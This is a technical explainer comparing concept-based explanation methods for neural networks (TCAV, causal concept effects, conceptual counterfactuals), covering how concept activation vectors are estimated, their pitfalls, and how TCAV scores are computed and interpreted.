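# Concept-based explanation of neural networks: TCAV, causal concept effects and conceptual counterfactuals compared

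## What it means for a concept to influence a prediction

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour in terms of properties that people can name and recognise. When an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", the explanation estimates how much the stripes contributed to that label, as distinct from the animal's outline or the dry grass behind it. Researchers developed these methods mainly for image classifiers and later applied them to language models, where the concept might be the quality of service in a restaurant review. The methods are useful largely for auditing. For example, a skin-cancer classifier can reach good accuracy by relying on the surgical pen marks around a lesion, which a hospital would want to know before using it.

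There are several reasonable ways to define a concept's "influence" on a prediction, including those used by Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), the causal concept effect (CaCE) and conceptual counterfactuals. These methods can give conflicting results for the same network and concept, mostly because they are designed to answer different questions. Distinguishing those questions requires a few terms from neural networks and the study of causes.

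### Layers, activations, logits and gradients

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The network passes this list through layers, each of which computes a new list from the previous one. The list a layer computes for a given input is that layer's activation. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, write $f_l(x)$ for the activation of layer $l$ on input $x$. The activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. This space is usually large. For example, a layer with 512 channels on a 7-by-7 grid has 25,088 dimensions. The network finally computes one number per class, the logit, written $h_k(x)$ for class $k$. It then converts the logits into probabilities and predicts the class with the highest probability.

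A network can be thought of as two parts, split at some layer. The lower part turns a picture into an activation, and the upper part turns the activation into logits. An experimenter can change the activation and run the upper part on the result, without a new picture.

A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the pixels has one slope for each pixel, which is the rate at which the logit would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter. If the slope is 0.2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.002. We can also take the gradient with respect to an activation, which gives slopes for numbers inside the network.

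### Why important pixels do not answer the question

Saliency maps, a popular older kind of explanation, colour each pixel of a picture according to its slope or a related quantity. Suppose the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank. The flank has stripes, but it also has black and white colouring, a curved shape and a hairy texture. *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (2023) points out that highlighting a region doesn't show whether its colour or its pattern mattered. Maps of word importance in a text have the same limitation. A map of a restaurant review may highlight "waited" and "forty", but the reader must still guess that the relevant concept is slow service, which another reviewer could express without either word.

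Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a map from the vector space of a network's state, whose axes are pixels or individual neurons, to the space people think in, whose axes are concepts. The difficulty is that no pixel axis corresponds to "striped". They propose using examples to find a direction in activation space that does, then taking the slope of the logit along that direction.

They also criticize saliency maps for two other reasons. Each map covers only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps and judge by eye. The user also cannot choose which concept a map shows. If the ears are brighter in the map of one cat picture than in another, it is hard to say how much ears matter to the prediction "cat".

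### Specifying a concept

Researchers disagree on what a concept is, as Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) note in their review *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) uses a broad working definition, in which a concept is any notion that can be described in natural language and attached as a label to an input or part of it. This includes textures such as "striped", colours, materials, whole objects, parts such as a leg, and properties of the whole image such as rain or low contrast. The label may be a yes or no, one of several categories, or a quantity.

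In practice, a concept is defined mostly by a set of examples. For "striped", an analyst collects a probe set of pictures with and without stripes. These pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be a class the network predicts. Kim and colleagues ran some experiments with 30 pictures from a search engine. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) used 100 positive and 100 negative examples for each of 170 concepts.

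The method defines a concept by whatever separates the two sets of pictures, regardless of the name the analyst gives it. If most of the striped examples show animals outdoors, the concept tested as "striped" is some mixture of stripes, fur and daylight.

### Encoded in the network, or used by it

A layer encodes a concept if one can recover the concept from the layer's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations alone whether the input had the concept. They train the probe separately, after the network is finished, so its success shows only that the activations contain information about the concept. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the network may not use that information for its own task.

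*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, uses the properties that probes can detect in it. The researchers trained probes for six grammatical and semantic properties, then removed each property from the model's final representation, as far as a linear classifier could find it, and measured how well the model still predicted words. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing that information did not reduce word accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut word accuracy from 94% to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much word accuracy fell.

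However, Elazar and colleagues intervened near the end of the network, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. When they masked the words that the model had to predict, removing the phrase-start information lowered accuracy slightly, by 0.8 points. So a claim that a network uses a concept, or does not, is a claim about a particular layer and task.

A weak probe result also does not establish that a layer's activations are irrelevant to a prediction. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show this with one small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, trained to count simple shapes in synthetic images. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another. In the final layers, a probe on the patches containing objects recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, yet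 copying those patches' activations did not change the predicted count. In the middle layers, the probe was much less accurate, but copying the activations of a single patch could change the predicted count from one to two.

For audits the worry is false alarms. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a certain artificial microscope-lens artifact, then audited it on sets of pictures where the artifact accompanied melanoma more and more often. The score from a linear probe rose with that correlation, to as much as 12% of the total importance across all the concepts tested, and scores based on concept activation vectors stayed high throughout. The network could not have learned the artifact as a shortcut. (It does not quite follow that pasting the artifact into a picture would leave the output unchanged, since networks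 can respond to things they never met in training. Settling that would take an experiment on the inputs.)

TCAV falls between measuring encoding and measuring use. It gets a concept's direction from a classifier, much as a probe does, which is evidence of encoding. It then takes the slope of the logit along that direction, which is meant as evidence of use.

### One prediction or a whole class

A local explanation covers one input, such as why a network labeled a particular photograph "zebra", while a global explanation covers many, typically every input of a class. Global explanations are more useful for deciding whether to deploy a network, but they can hide variation. If adding stripes raises the logit by 2 on half of the pictures and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the logit changes on every picture.

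Global explanations are also more exposed to confounding, an association between a concept and a prediction that arises from something else related to both. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) make this problem central to their case in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They imagine a set of street photographs in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. The classifier recognises bicycles without relying on cars, so editing the cars out barely changes its bicycle score. An analyst who only compares pictures with and without cars will still find much higher bicycle scores in the pictures with cars, and may conclude that cars influence the score.

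### Observing, intervening and imagining

Editing the cars out of a picture, unlike comparing existing pictures, is an intervention, which sets the concept to a chosen value and leaves everything else to run as before. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, writes $P(Y=y \mid do(X=x))$ for the probability of an outcome under an intervention, to distinguish it from the ordinary conditional probability $P(Y=y \mid X=x)$. The extra symbol is necessary because we cannot determine from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. For the same reason, Pearl argues, statistics alone can neither detect confounding nor correct for it, so some causal assumption has to come from outside the data.

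A structural causal model (SCM) is a way of writing such assumptions down. It consists of equations, one for each variable, that say how the variable arises from its causes and from random noise. Goyal and colleagues use a simple one for images:

$$(C_0, \dots, C_k) = h(\epsilon_C), \qquad I = g(C_0, \dots, C_k, \epsilon_I).$$

A process $h$ generates the concepts $C_0, \dots, C_k$ (stripes, grass, time of day) and may well make them correlated. A second process $g$ turns them into an image $I$, and the classifier outputs $f(I)$. The noise terms $\epsilon_C$ and $\epsilon_I$ represent everything else that affects the concepts and the image. Intervening on stripes means overwriting the value that $h$ gave to $C_0$ while leaving $g$ unchanged. This assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which fails when two concepts exclude each other.

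An analyst can run the step from image to output as often as they like, because that step is the network itself. Medicine lacks this advantage, since nobody has the equation that leads from taking an aspirin to the end of a headache. The difficulty is all in $g$, because someone has to produce the same photograph with a plain-coated animal in it.

Counterfactuals go one step beyond interventions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) distinguish three levels of causal question: seeing, doing and imagining. "Will aspirin cure my headache?" is a question about doing. "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about imagining, because it asks how a case that has already happened would have gone otherwise. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from a lower level almost never settle questions at a higher one. For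 images, the counterfactual holds fixed the noise behind one photograph, so that pose, light and background stay the same, and changes only the stripes.

In the literature on explanations, "counterfactual" often has a looser meaning: a small change that would have altered the prediction, with no SCM involved. Conceptual counterfactuals come from that tradition.

### Three questions about stripes

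TCAV measures the share of zebra pictures for which a tiny step in the "striped" direction inside the network would raise the zebra logit. CaCE measures the average difference in the network's output between giving the pictures stripes and taking the stripes away. Conceptual counterfactuals work on one picture, such as a zebra that the network labelled a dog, and find which small additions or removals of concepts would change the prediction to the one we want.

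Goyal and colleagues describe a case where TCAV and the causal effect give different results. They trained a classifier to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, on data where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction whichever colour a bar had, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But the TCAV score for colour was 1.0, the highest possible. The correlation between colour and class probably caused this misleading score, though that is their guess.

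### "Counterfactual concept vector"

People use this phrase when discussing all these methods, and it is not the fixed name of any one of them. It can mean a concept vector used to build a counterfactual. Abid and colleagues, for example, add a weighted sum of concept vectors to the activation of a misclassified image until the label changes. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) adds a concept vector to the compressed code of a chest X-ray, or subtracts it, and decodes the result into a new image. In both cases the concept vectors come from ordinary, unpaired examples.

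It can also mean a vector computed from counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept. The classic illustration is the difference between a language model's vectors for "king" and "queen". Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, call such a difference a "counterfactual intervention vector". *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) takes 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" and averages the differences between their activations. Both sentences are about a chef, so subtracting one activation from the other largely removes the chef's contribution, which is the advantage of using pairs over two unrelated sets of examples.

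Good pairs are harder to find for images. As noted in *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026), a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 nearly always differ in style and stroke width too. The paper therefore matches each 2 with a 3 to minimize the total distance between paired activations, assuming that a 2 and a 3 with nearby activations differ only in the digit.

A vector can be counterfactual in both senses if someone computes it from pairs and then adds it to an activation to flip a prediction. Some authors use "concept vector" for a different object. In Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the target concept vector is a list of desired values, one for each named concept, and involves no direction in activation space.

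## Learning a concept direction from examples

TCAV represents a concept as a direction, which Kim and colleagues call a concept activation vector (CAV). Several methods can compute a CAV from the same probe set. The results are often similar, but they can lead to different conclusions about whether a network is sensitive to the concept.

### From a probe set to a vector

The negative examples for "striped" in the probe set are usually random photographs. The analyst computes the layer's activation for every positive and negative example. A convolutional network detects the same patterns at every position in an image, and its activation is a grid with several channels at each position. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one list, so a channel's values at the top left and bottom right become separate dimensions.

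They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier gives an activation $a$ the score

$$w \cdot a + b,$$

where $w \cdot a$ means multiplying the matching entries of $w$ and $a$ and adding up the results. It predicts "striped" if the score is positive. The activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Rescaled to length 1, it is the CAV.

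Usually, many boundaries can separate the sets of examples. The most common classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), uses the one with the widest margin, meaning the gap between the boundary and the nearest examples. If no boundary separates the sets, the SVM allows some errors, subject to a penalty that the analyst sets. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that the classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy.

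The classifier's accuracy has to be measured on pictures held out of training. In a layer with 25,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 60 pictures from 60 others, even if they were assigned to the two sets at random. The procedure therefore always produces a vector, whether or not the network encodes anything like the concept.

A simple way to check a CAV is to sort new pictures by their cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the three most similar pictures showed pinstripes.

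The negative examples also affect the vector. To compare stripes with other textures, Kim and colleagues use dotted and meshed textures as the negatives instead of random photographs. The result, which they call a relative CAV, points from the other textures towards stripes, so it leaves out much of what textures have in common.

### Subtracting one average from another

A simpler method needs no classifier. The analyst averages the positive activations, averages the negative ones, and subtracts:

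$$v = \bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}.$$

Several recent methods find the same direction as the difference of means. The "pattern-based CAV" in *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) predicts each number in the activation from the label, whereas a classifier predicts the label from the activation. For a yes-or-no label, the slopes of those predictions are the difference of means, up to a constant factor. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of all the examples from the mean of the positive ones. The resulting vector is shorter than the difference of means but has the same direction, because the overall mean lies on the line between the two group means.

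To see how the two approaches are related, it helps to look at an older classifier, linear discriminant analysis. Its vector is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\bar{a}_{+} - \bar{a}_{-}),$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records how the activations vary, and vary together, within each set. Multiplying by its inverse plays down the directions in which examples of the same set differ a lot. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the correction changes only the length, and the classifier and the difference of means agree. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that in high-dimensional layers this agreement extends to SVMs, under the same strong assumption.

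Their measurements on seven image networks suggest that SVM CAVs and difference-of-means CAVs are similar but not identical. The average cosine similarity between them was 0.81–0.90, and their accuracies were within three points of each other. Averaging was about 46 times faster. It was also more stable when the researchers kept the concept pictures and drew new random negatives. The cosine similarity between the resulting vectors was 0.60–0.83 for averaging and 0.22–0.45 for the SVM, though some of the SVM's variation came from randomness in its training. *α-TCAV* (2026) treats a CAV as a random vector because of this kind of variation.

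Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) also choose the difference of means in *ConEx*, citing the sensitivity of SVMs to outliers and to the choice of examples. But finding the correct direction matters more than stability, since a method could give the same wrong direction every time.

### Reading directions and writing directions

*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) distinguishes a concept's decoding direction, which extracts the concept from an activation, from its encoding direction, along which the activation moves when more of the concept is present. TCAV is meant to estimate how the logit would change if the input had slightly more of the concept, so it needs the encoding direction, but a classifier learns a decoding direction.

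A layer with only two numbers is enough to show the difference. Let

$$a_1 = s + n, \qquad a_2 = n.$$

Here the concept $s$ is 1 for a picture with stripes and 0 for one without. The noise $n$, perhaps the brightness of the background, varies between −1 and 1 regardless of the stripes. Adding stripes to a picture moves its activation by $(1, 0)$, so that is the writing direction.

Alone, $a_1$ is an unreliable sign of stripes, because a bright background also raises it. But $a_1 - a_2$ equals $s$ exactly, so the best classifier subtracts $a_2$, and its vector points along $(1, -1)$. The $-1$ cancels noise and does not reflect any effect of stripes on $a_2$. The difference of means is $(1, 0)$, because $n$ has the same average in both sets.

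Now suppose that the rest of the network uses only $a_2$, so the logit is $a_2$ and its gradient is $(0, 1)$. The two CAVs give these conceptual sensitivities, before rescaling to length 1:

$$(0,1)\cdot(1,-1) = -1, \qquad (0,1)\cdot(1,0) = 0.$$

An analyst using the classifier's CAV would wrongly conclude that stripes count against the class. Adding stripes never changes $a_2$, so they have no effect, which is what the analyst would conclude from the difference of means.

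Pahde and colleagues ran a similar experiment with simulated data. They built a linear model that was insensitive to a concept, then rotated the direction of the noise. Sensitivity measured with the difference of means stayed at zero, while sensitivity measured with a classifier changed with the angle of the noise. They credit the underlying point to research on brain imaging, where scientists had been interpreting classifier weights as maps of brain activity.

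### When a second concept comes along

The difference of means has a weakness of its own. Let the activation be $(s, t)$, where $t$ is a second concept, perhaps grass, which the layer records separately. Suppose that grass appears in 90% of the striped examples and 10% of the others. The averages are then $(1, 0.9)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, and their difference is

$$(1, 0.9) - (0, 0.1) = (1, 0.8).$$

If the logit is just $t$, this CAV gives a sensitivity to stripes of 0.8. This wrongly attributes the effect of the grass to the stripes, because adding stripes without changing the grass would not change the logit.

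The classifier does better here. A hard-margin SVM, which allows no errors, gives the direction $(1, 0)$. Some striped pictures have no grass and some plain ones do, so a boundary based on grass would be worse than one based on stripes alone. A single exception of either kind is enough to produce this result.

The SVM's vector also depends on the penalty for errors. If the penalty is very low and the two sets are equally large, every example has equal weight in the vector, which then has exactly the direction of the difference of means. As the penalty rises, the vector moves towards the hard-margin solution. An analyst who leaves the penalty at a software package's default has therefore chosen, probably without knowing it, a point between the two methods.

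So neither method is safe in general. The difference of means is right if everything other than the concept is balanced between the positives and the negatives. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume this in their model of activations, where the amount of unrelated signal doesn't depend on whether the concept is present. An analyst can try to make the assumption true, for example by adding striped pictures without grass until grass is equally common in both sets. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept are better still. But balancing would not correct the classifier in the first example, because $(1, -1)$ is the correct solution to the problem it was solving.

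This gives some reason to prefer the difference of means for TCAV, together with a carefully chosen probe set. Pahde and colleagues' experiments on trained networks also support using the difference of means. They added timestamps to some melanoma pictures, brightened some X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. Because they could produce each picture with and without the concept, they could measure the true writing direction as the difference between the two activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, and for all three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the SVM's vector was. As expected, the SVM was better at separating the examples.

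The choice of method affected conclusions about the birds. A network has to use the one body part that defines a species, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from the neutral value of 0.5. The difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible on all three networks tested, while classifier CAVs fell short of this on two. However, the bird generator chose all the other body parts at random, and the difference of means is known to work in that situation. The experiment therefore does not test cases where concepts occur together, such as grass with stripes.

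Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to repair networks by retraining them with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp. In VGG16, the share of the explanation that fell on the timestamp dropped from 62% to 26% with the difference-of-means CAV, but only to 54% with the best classifier CAV. In a ResNet18, the share barely fell, from 30% to 28%, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 84% to 76%.

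A reading direction is the right choice for some purposes. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier CAVs for deciding whether a picture contains a concept, as in networks that first score a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores.

### What the examples bring with them

In real probe sets, many things vary along with the concept, and no one has a full list of them. To test how much this matters, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, learned CAVs for 32 concepts in the same scene classifier, once from ADE20k and once from Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. The CAVs detected their concepts well. A random picture with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was below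 0.1. For "ceiling" it was 0.27, and for "rock" it was slightly negative.

The researchers suspect that the gap arises because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Unstable classifiers may also explain part of the gap, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found low similarities between SVM CAVs even when the concept pictures were identical. Either explanation is a problem for an analyst with only one probe set, because a classifier can detect a concept well without identifying a unique direction for it. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe pictures that resemble the network's training data.

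"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" also found that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. That makes it doubtful that the network first recognises the parts and then infers the room. Longer lists of concepts are also harder for people to use. In a study, 125 participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 concepts and 57% when it had 32.

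Concepts that occur together in the training data can have similar concept activation vectors (CAVs), which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. To study this under controlled conditions, they generated Elements, a dataset of images containing several simple shapes with various colours and textures, and trained networks on three versions of it. When colours and shapes were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the cosine similarity between the two CAVs was slightly positive. When red and triangle always occurred together, the two CAVs were nearly as similar to each other as CAVs trained repeatedly for a single concept.

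This carried over to the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high scores only for stripes and triangles. The second also had a high score for red, although the class isn't defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network used red, because it classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly. That accuracy supports their view but doesn't prove it, since a network can classify every striped triangle correctly and still give the red ones a higher logit. Recolouring the triangles and checking whether the logit changes would settle the question.

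Concepts that exclude each other can also be negatively entangled. In Elements, the CAV for "red" often had a negative cosine similarity with those for "green" and "blue", so a step along it means "more red, less green and less blue".

The researchers then applied CAVs to a real task, using a network they had trained to recognise melanoma. They tested clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. With random pictures as negatives, the clinical CAVs were only 50–65% accurate (guessing would give 50%). Using negatives that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%. CAVs for the shortcuts reached 80–90%.

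But the new negatives changed what the CAVs represented. The CAV for regular vascular structures was now most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures, with a cosine similarity of 0.11, compared with zero or less for the others. Both concepts used pictures without vascular structures as negatives, so both vectors probably pointed partly towards "has vascular structures". Although the vectors did not represent their labels, the TCAV scores looked medically plausible, with irregular features raising the melanoma score consistently across layers. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could support an interpretation.

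### Other layers and other positions

An analyst also has to choose a layer, and the choice can change the result. Nicolson and colleagues tested how the concept "cross" influenced the class "solid red squares" in one Elements network. The TCAV score suggested a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although CAVs for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs, stripes seemed to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in one late layer and no influence in earlier ones.

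To measure how often layers disagree, they counted how many layers put a score on the same side of the score for random directions. They converted the count to a measure that is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a set of classes and concepts on the ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases, but 23% and 14% of cases had a value of 0.5 or lower. A single layer therefore usually gives the majority answer, but an analyst who tests only that layer can't tell whether the case is an exception.

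There is a mathematical reason to expect some disagreement. Let $f$ be the function that turns activations in a lower layer into activations in a higher one. For a vector $u$ in the lower layer to have an exact counterpart $v$ in the higher layer, we would need

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

for every activation $a$. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires $f$ to be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step $u$. Neural networks are not like that. Many of them replace negative numbers with zero between layers, so adding 1 to a number raises the result by 1 if the number was 2 and by nothing if it was −3. For a single input, a tiny step in the lower layer does correspond to a definite step in the higher one, but the step differs from input to input, and a CAV is the same vector for all of them.

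A CAV depends on where the concept appears in the probe pictures, because flattening gives each place in the grid its own entries in the vector. Nicolson and colleagues undo the flattening and compute the length of the vector at each grid position, which shows where in the picture the CAV is sensitive. Probe pictures with stripes only on the left produced a CAV with almost no length on the right. This dependence on position can be a flaw in a probe set or a useful tool. For a network trained to find "striped triangles on the left", the CAV for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no better than random directions.

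In the melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe pictures made the CAVs for the possible shortcuts more accurate, although the dark-border CAV remained lopsided. Even with flipping, the results for rulers conflicted. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma score at one layer and lower it at a later layer, and the accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than a percentage point.

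### Concepts that no flat boundary separates

All of these methods represent a concept by one direction, and some concepts may not have one. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Training pushes the network to make the four classes separable, but not to put the two striped animals on the same side. Suppose tigers are at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. No straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones. The difference of means gives no direction either, because both groups average to $(0, 0)$.

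Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space. They use an SVM that compares activations by their closeness, so it can draw curved boundaries and enclose separate clusters. In networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species, this SVM recognised concepts in new examples substantially better than a linear classifier, especially in the last layers.

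A region has no single direction along which to take a slope, so they replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. Across the three datasets, the correlation between this share and how often the class really has the concept was between 0.86 and 1.00, compared with 0.52–0.74 for TCAV scores. They take this as a sign of better explanations, but the share is computed without the upper part of the network, so it would be the same if the network ignored the concept. For example, yellow wings could be common in a bird species but have no effect on its logit. The method is therefore better than TCAV at showing what a layer encodes, but it doesn't measure whether the network uses that information.

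Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the slope and let the direction vary from input to input. They train a second model, usually a partly retrained copy of the network, whose output $g(a)$ says how much of the concept an activation contains. The gradient $\nabla g$ is then the local direction in which the concept increases fastest. If $h$ is the class logit, their measure for a single concept is

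$$\frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla h}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}.$$

This measure is the change in the logit per unit of concept, for the smallest step that increases the concept. If $g$ is linear, its gradient is the classifier's vector everywhere, so the measure has the same sign as TCAV's conceptual sensitivity.

Conceptual sensitivity and Concept Gradient can differ in size, however. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, the logit is $10a_1 + a_2$, and the two concepts are $c_1 = 100a_1$ and $c_2 = a_2$. The logit then equals $0.1c_1 + c_2$, so a one-unit change in $c_2$ affects it ten times as much as a one-unit change in $c_1$. Concept Gradient gives these same values, 0.1 and 1. Conceptual sensitivity, computed with vectors of length 1, gives 10 and 1, which reverses the order. Bai and colleagues found that such extreme differences in scale rarely affected results on trained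 networks.

On a synthetic problem with curved concepts and a known answer, Concept Gradient's squared error was about a tenth of the best CAV's. On bird photographs, each method ranked 112 attributes by importance. Concept Gradient's top 30 included about 98% of the attributes each bird actually had, while TCAV's included between 61% and 73%, depending on the network. But an explanation again scores well on this test by naming what is in the picture, whether or not the network relies on it. Concept Gradient also needs enough labelled examples to train the second model, many more than the few dozen pictures used for a typical CAV.

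Calculating the effects of several concepts jointly raises a related problem. Suppose the logit is $x_0 + x_1$ and the concepts are $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1x_1$. Then the logit equals $10c_1 - 9c_0$, so raising $c_0$ with $c_1$ held fixed lowers it. Taken one at a time, both concepts seem to raise it. Bai and colleagues recommend treating concepts separately, because the joint calculation found only 31% of the labelled bird attributes. Their recommendation favours explanations that match human labels. Someone who wants to know the effect of one concept with the others held fixed would need the joint calculation.

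Even with a curved boundary, the direction that detects a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. In the example with shared noise, the perfect concept model is $g(a) = a_1 - a_2$, with gradient $(1, -1)$. For a logit equal to $a_2$, Concept Gradient gives −0.5, although adding stripes has no effect on the logit. The smallest change in activations that raises a concept detector's output does not, in general, match the change that adding stripes to the picture would cause.

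## The TCAV score and what its significance test shows

TCAV uses a CAV to compute a single score for a whole class. A significance test checks whether that score consistently differs from 0.5 when the analyst retrains the CAV with new random negatives.

### The slope along a concept direction

Let $a = f_l(x)$ be the activation of a zebra photograph at layer $l$, and let $v$ be the CAV for "striped", with length 1. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the upper part of the network, which turns an activation into the logit for class $k$. Kim and colleagues define conceptual sensitivity as the change in the logit per unit of distance along the CAV, for a vanishingly small step:

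$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(a)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a) \cdot v.$$

The step changes each number $a_i$ in the activation by $\epsilon v_i$, which changes the logit by about $\epsilon v_i$ times the slope for that number. Adding up these changes and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the dot product on the right. For example, if the gradient is $(3, -1)$ and the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $1.8 - 0.8 = 1.0$, so a step of length 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.01. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so once it has been computed for each picture, further concepts can be tested with little extra computation.

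A slope describes only how the logit responds to small changes in an activation. *Best of both worlds* (2021) points out that a large conceptual sensitivity indicates that the gradient and the CAV are closely aligned, but does not measure how much the concept contributed to the decision. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of striped area until a tenth of the picture is striped, then levels off. The slope is then zero for an ordinary zebra photograph, even though removing the stripes would lower the logit.

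Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tested whether conceptual sensitivity predicts how a network's output changes when the image changes. They trained a network to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue to give the network a reason to rely on contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and recorded how much the prediction moved. Conceptual sensitivity ranked pairs of images correctly by this movement only 45% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers' own method, which takes a step of length 10 along the CAV and runs the upper part of the network on the result, ranked them correctly 92% of the time. On pictures of clothes with altered textures, the gap was smaller, with 53% correct for conceptual sensitivity and 64% for their method. These results concern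 the size of the sensitivity for individual images, whereas TCAV uses only its sign, which could be right even if the size is uninformative.

### Counting signs

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs with positive conceptual sensitivity. If the class has $n$ inputs and the sensitivity is positive for $n_{+}$ of them,

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{n_{+}}{n}.$$

If the sensitivity to stripes is positive for 150 of 200 zebra photographs, the score is 0.75.

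*Best of both worlds* justifies using the sign by noting that the sensitivities have no known scale. Activations may be ten times larger in one layer than in another, so a step of length 1 is a much smaller relative change in the layer with larger activations. Rescaling the activations changes the size of a sensitivity but not its sign.

However, the score does not measure how large the sensitivities are. It is 1.0 whether 100 pictures each have a sensitivity of 0.001 or each have a sensitivity of 5. The score can also be high when the average sensitivity is negative. If 90 pictures have a sensitivity of 0.001 and the other 10 have a sensitivity of −5, the score is 0.9, but the average is about −0.5. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a different measure could take size into account.

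*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) uses a graded measure to audit networks that mark spoken English tests. The measure is the average cosine distance between the gradient and the CAV. It is 1 when the two are perpendicular, below 1 when the concept tends to raise the mark and above 1 when it tends to lower it. It distinguishes close alignment from slight alignment, but it ignores the length of the gradient, so it does not show how many marks a concept is worth.

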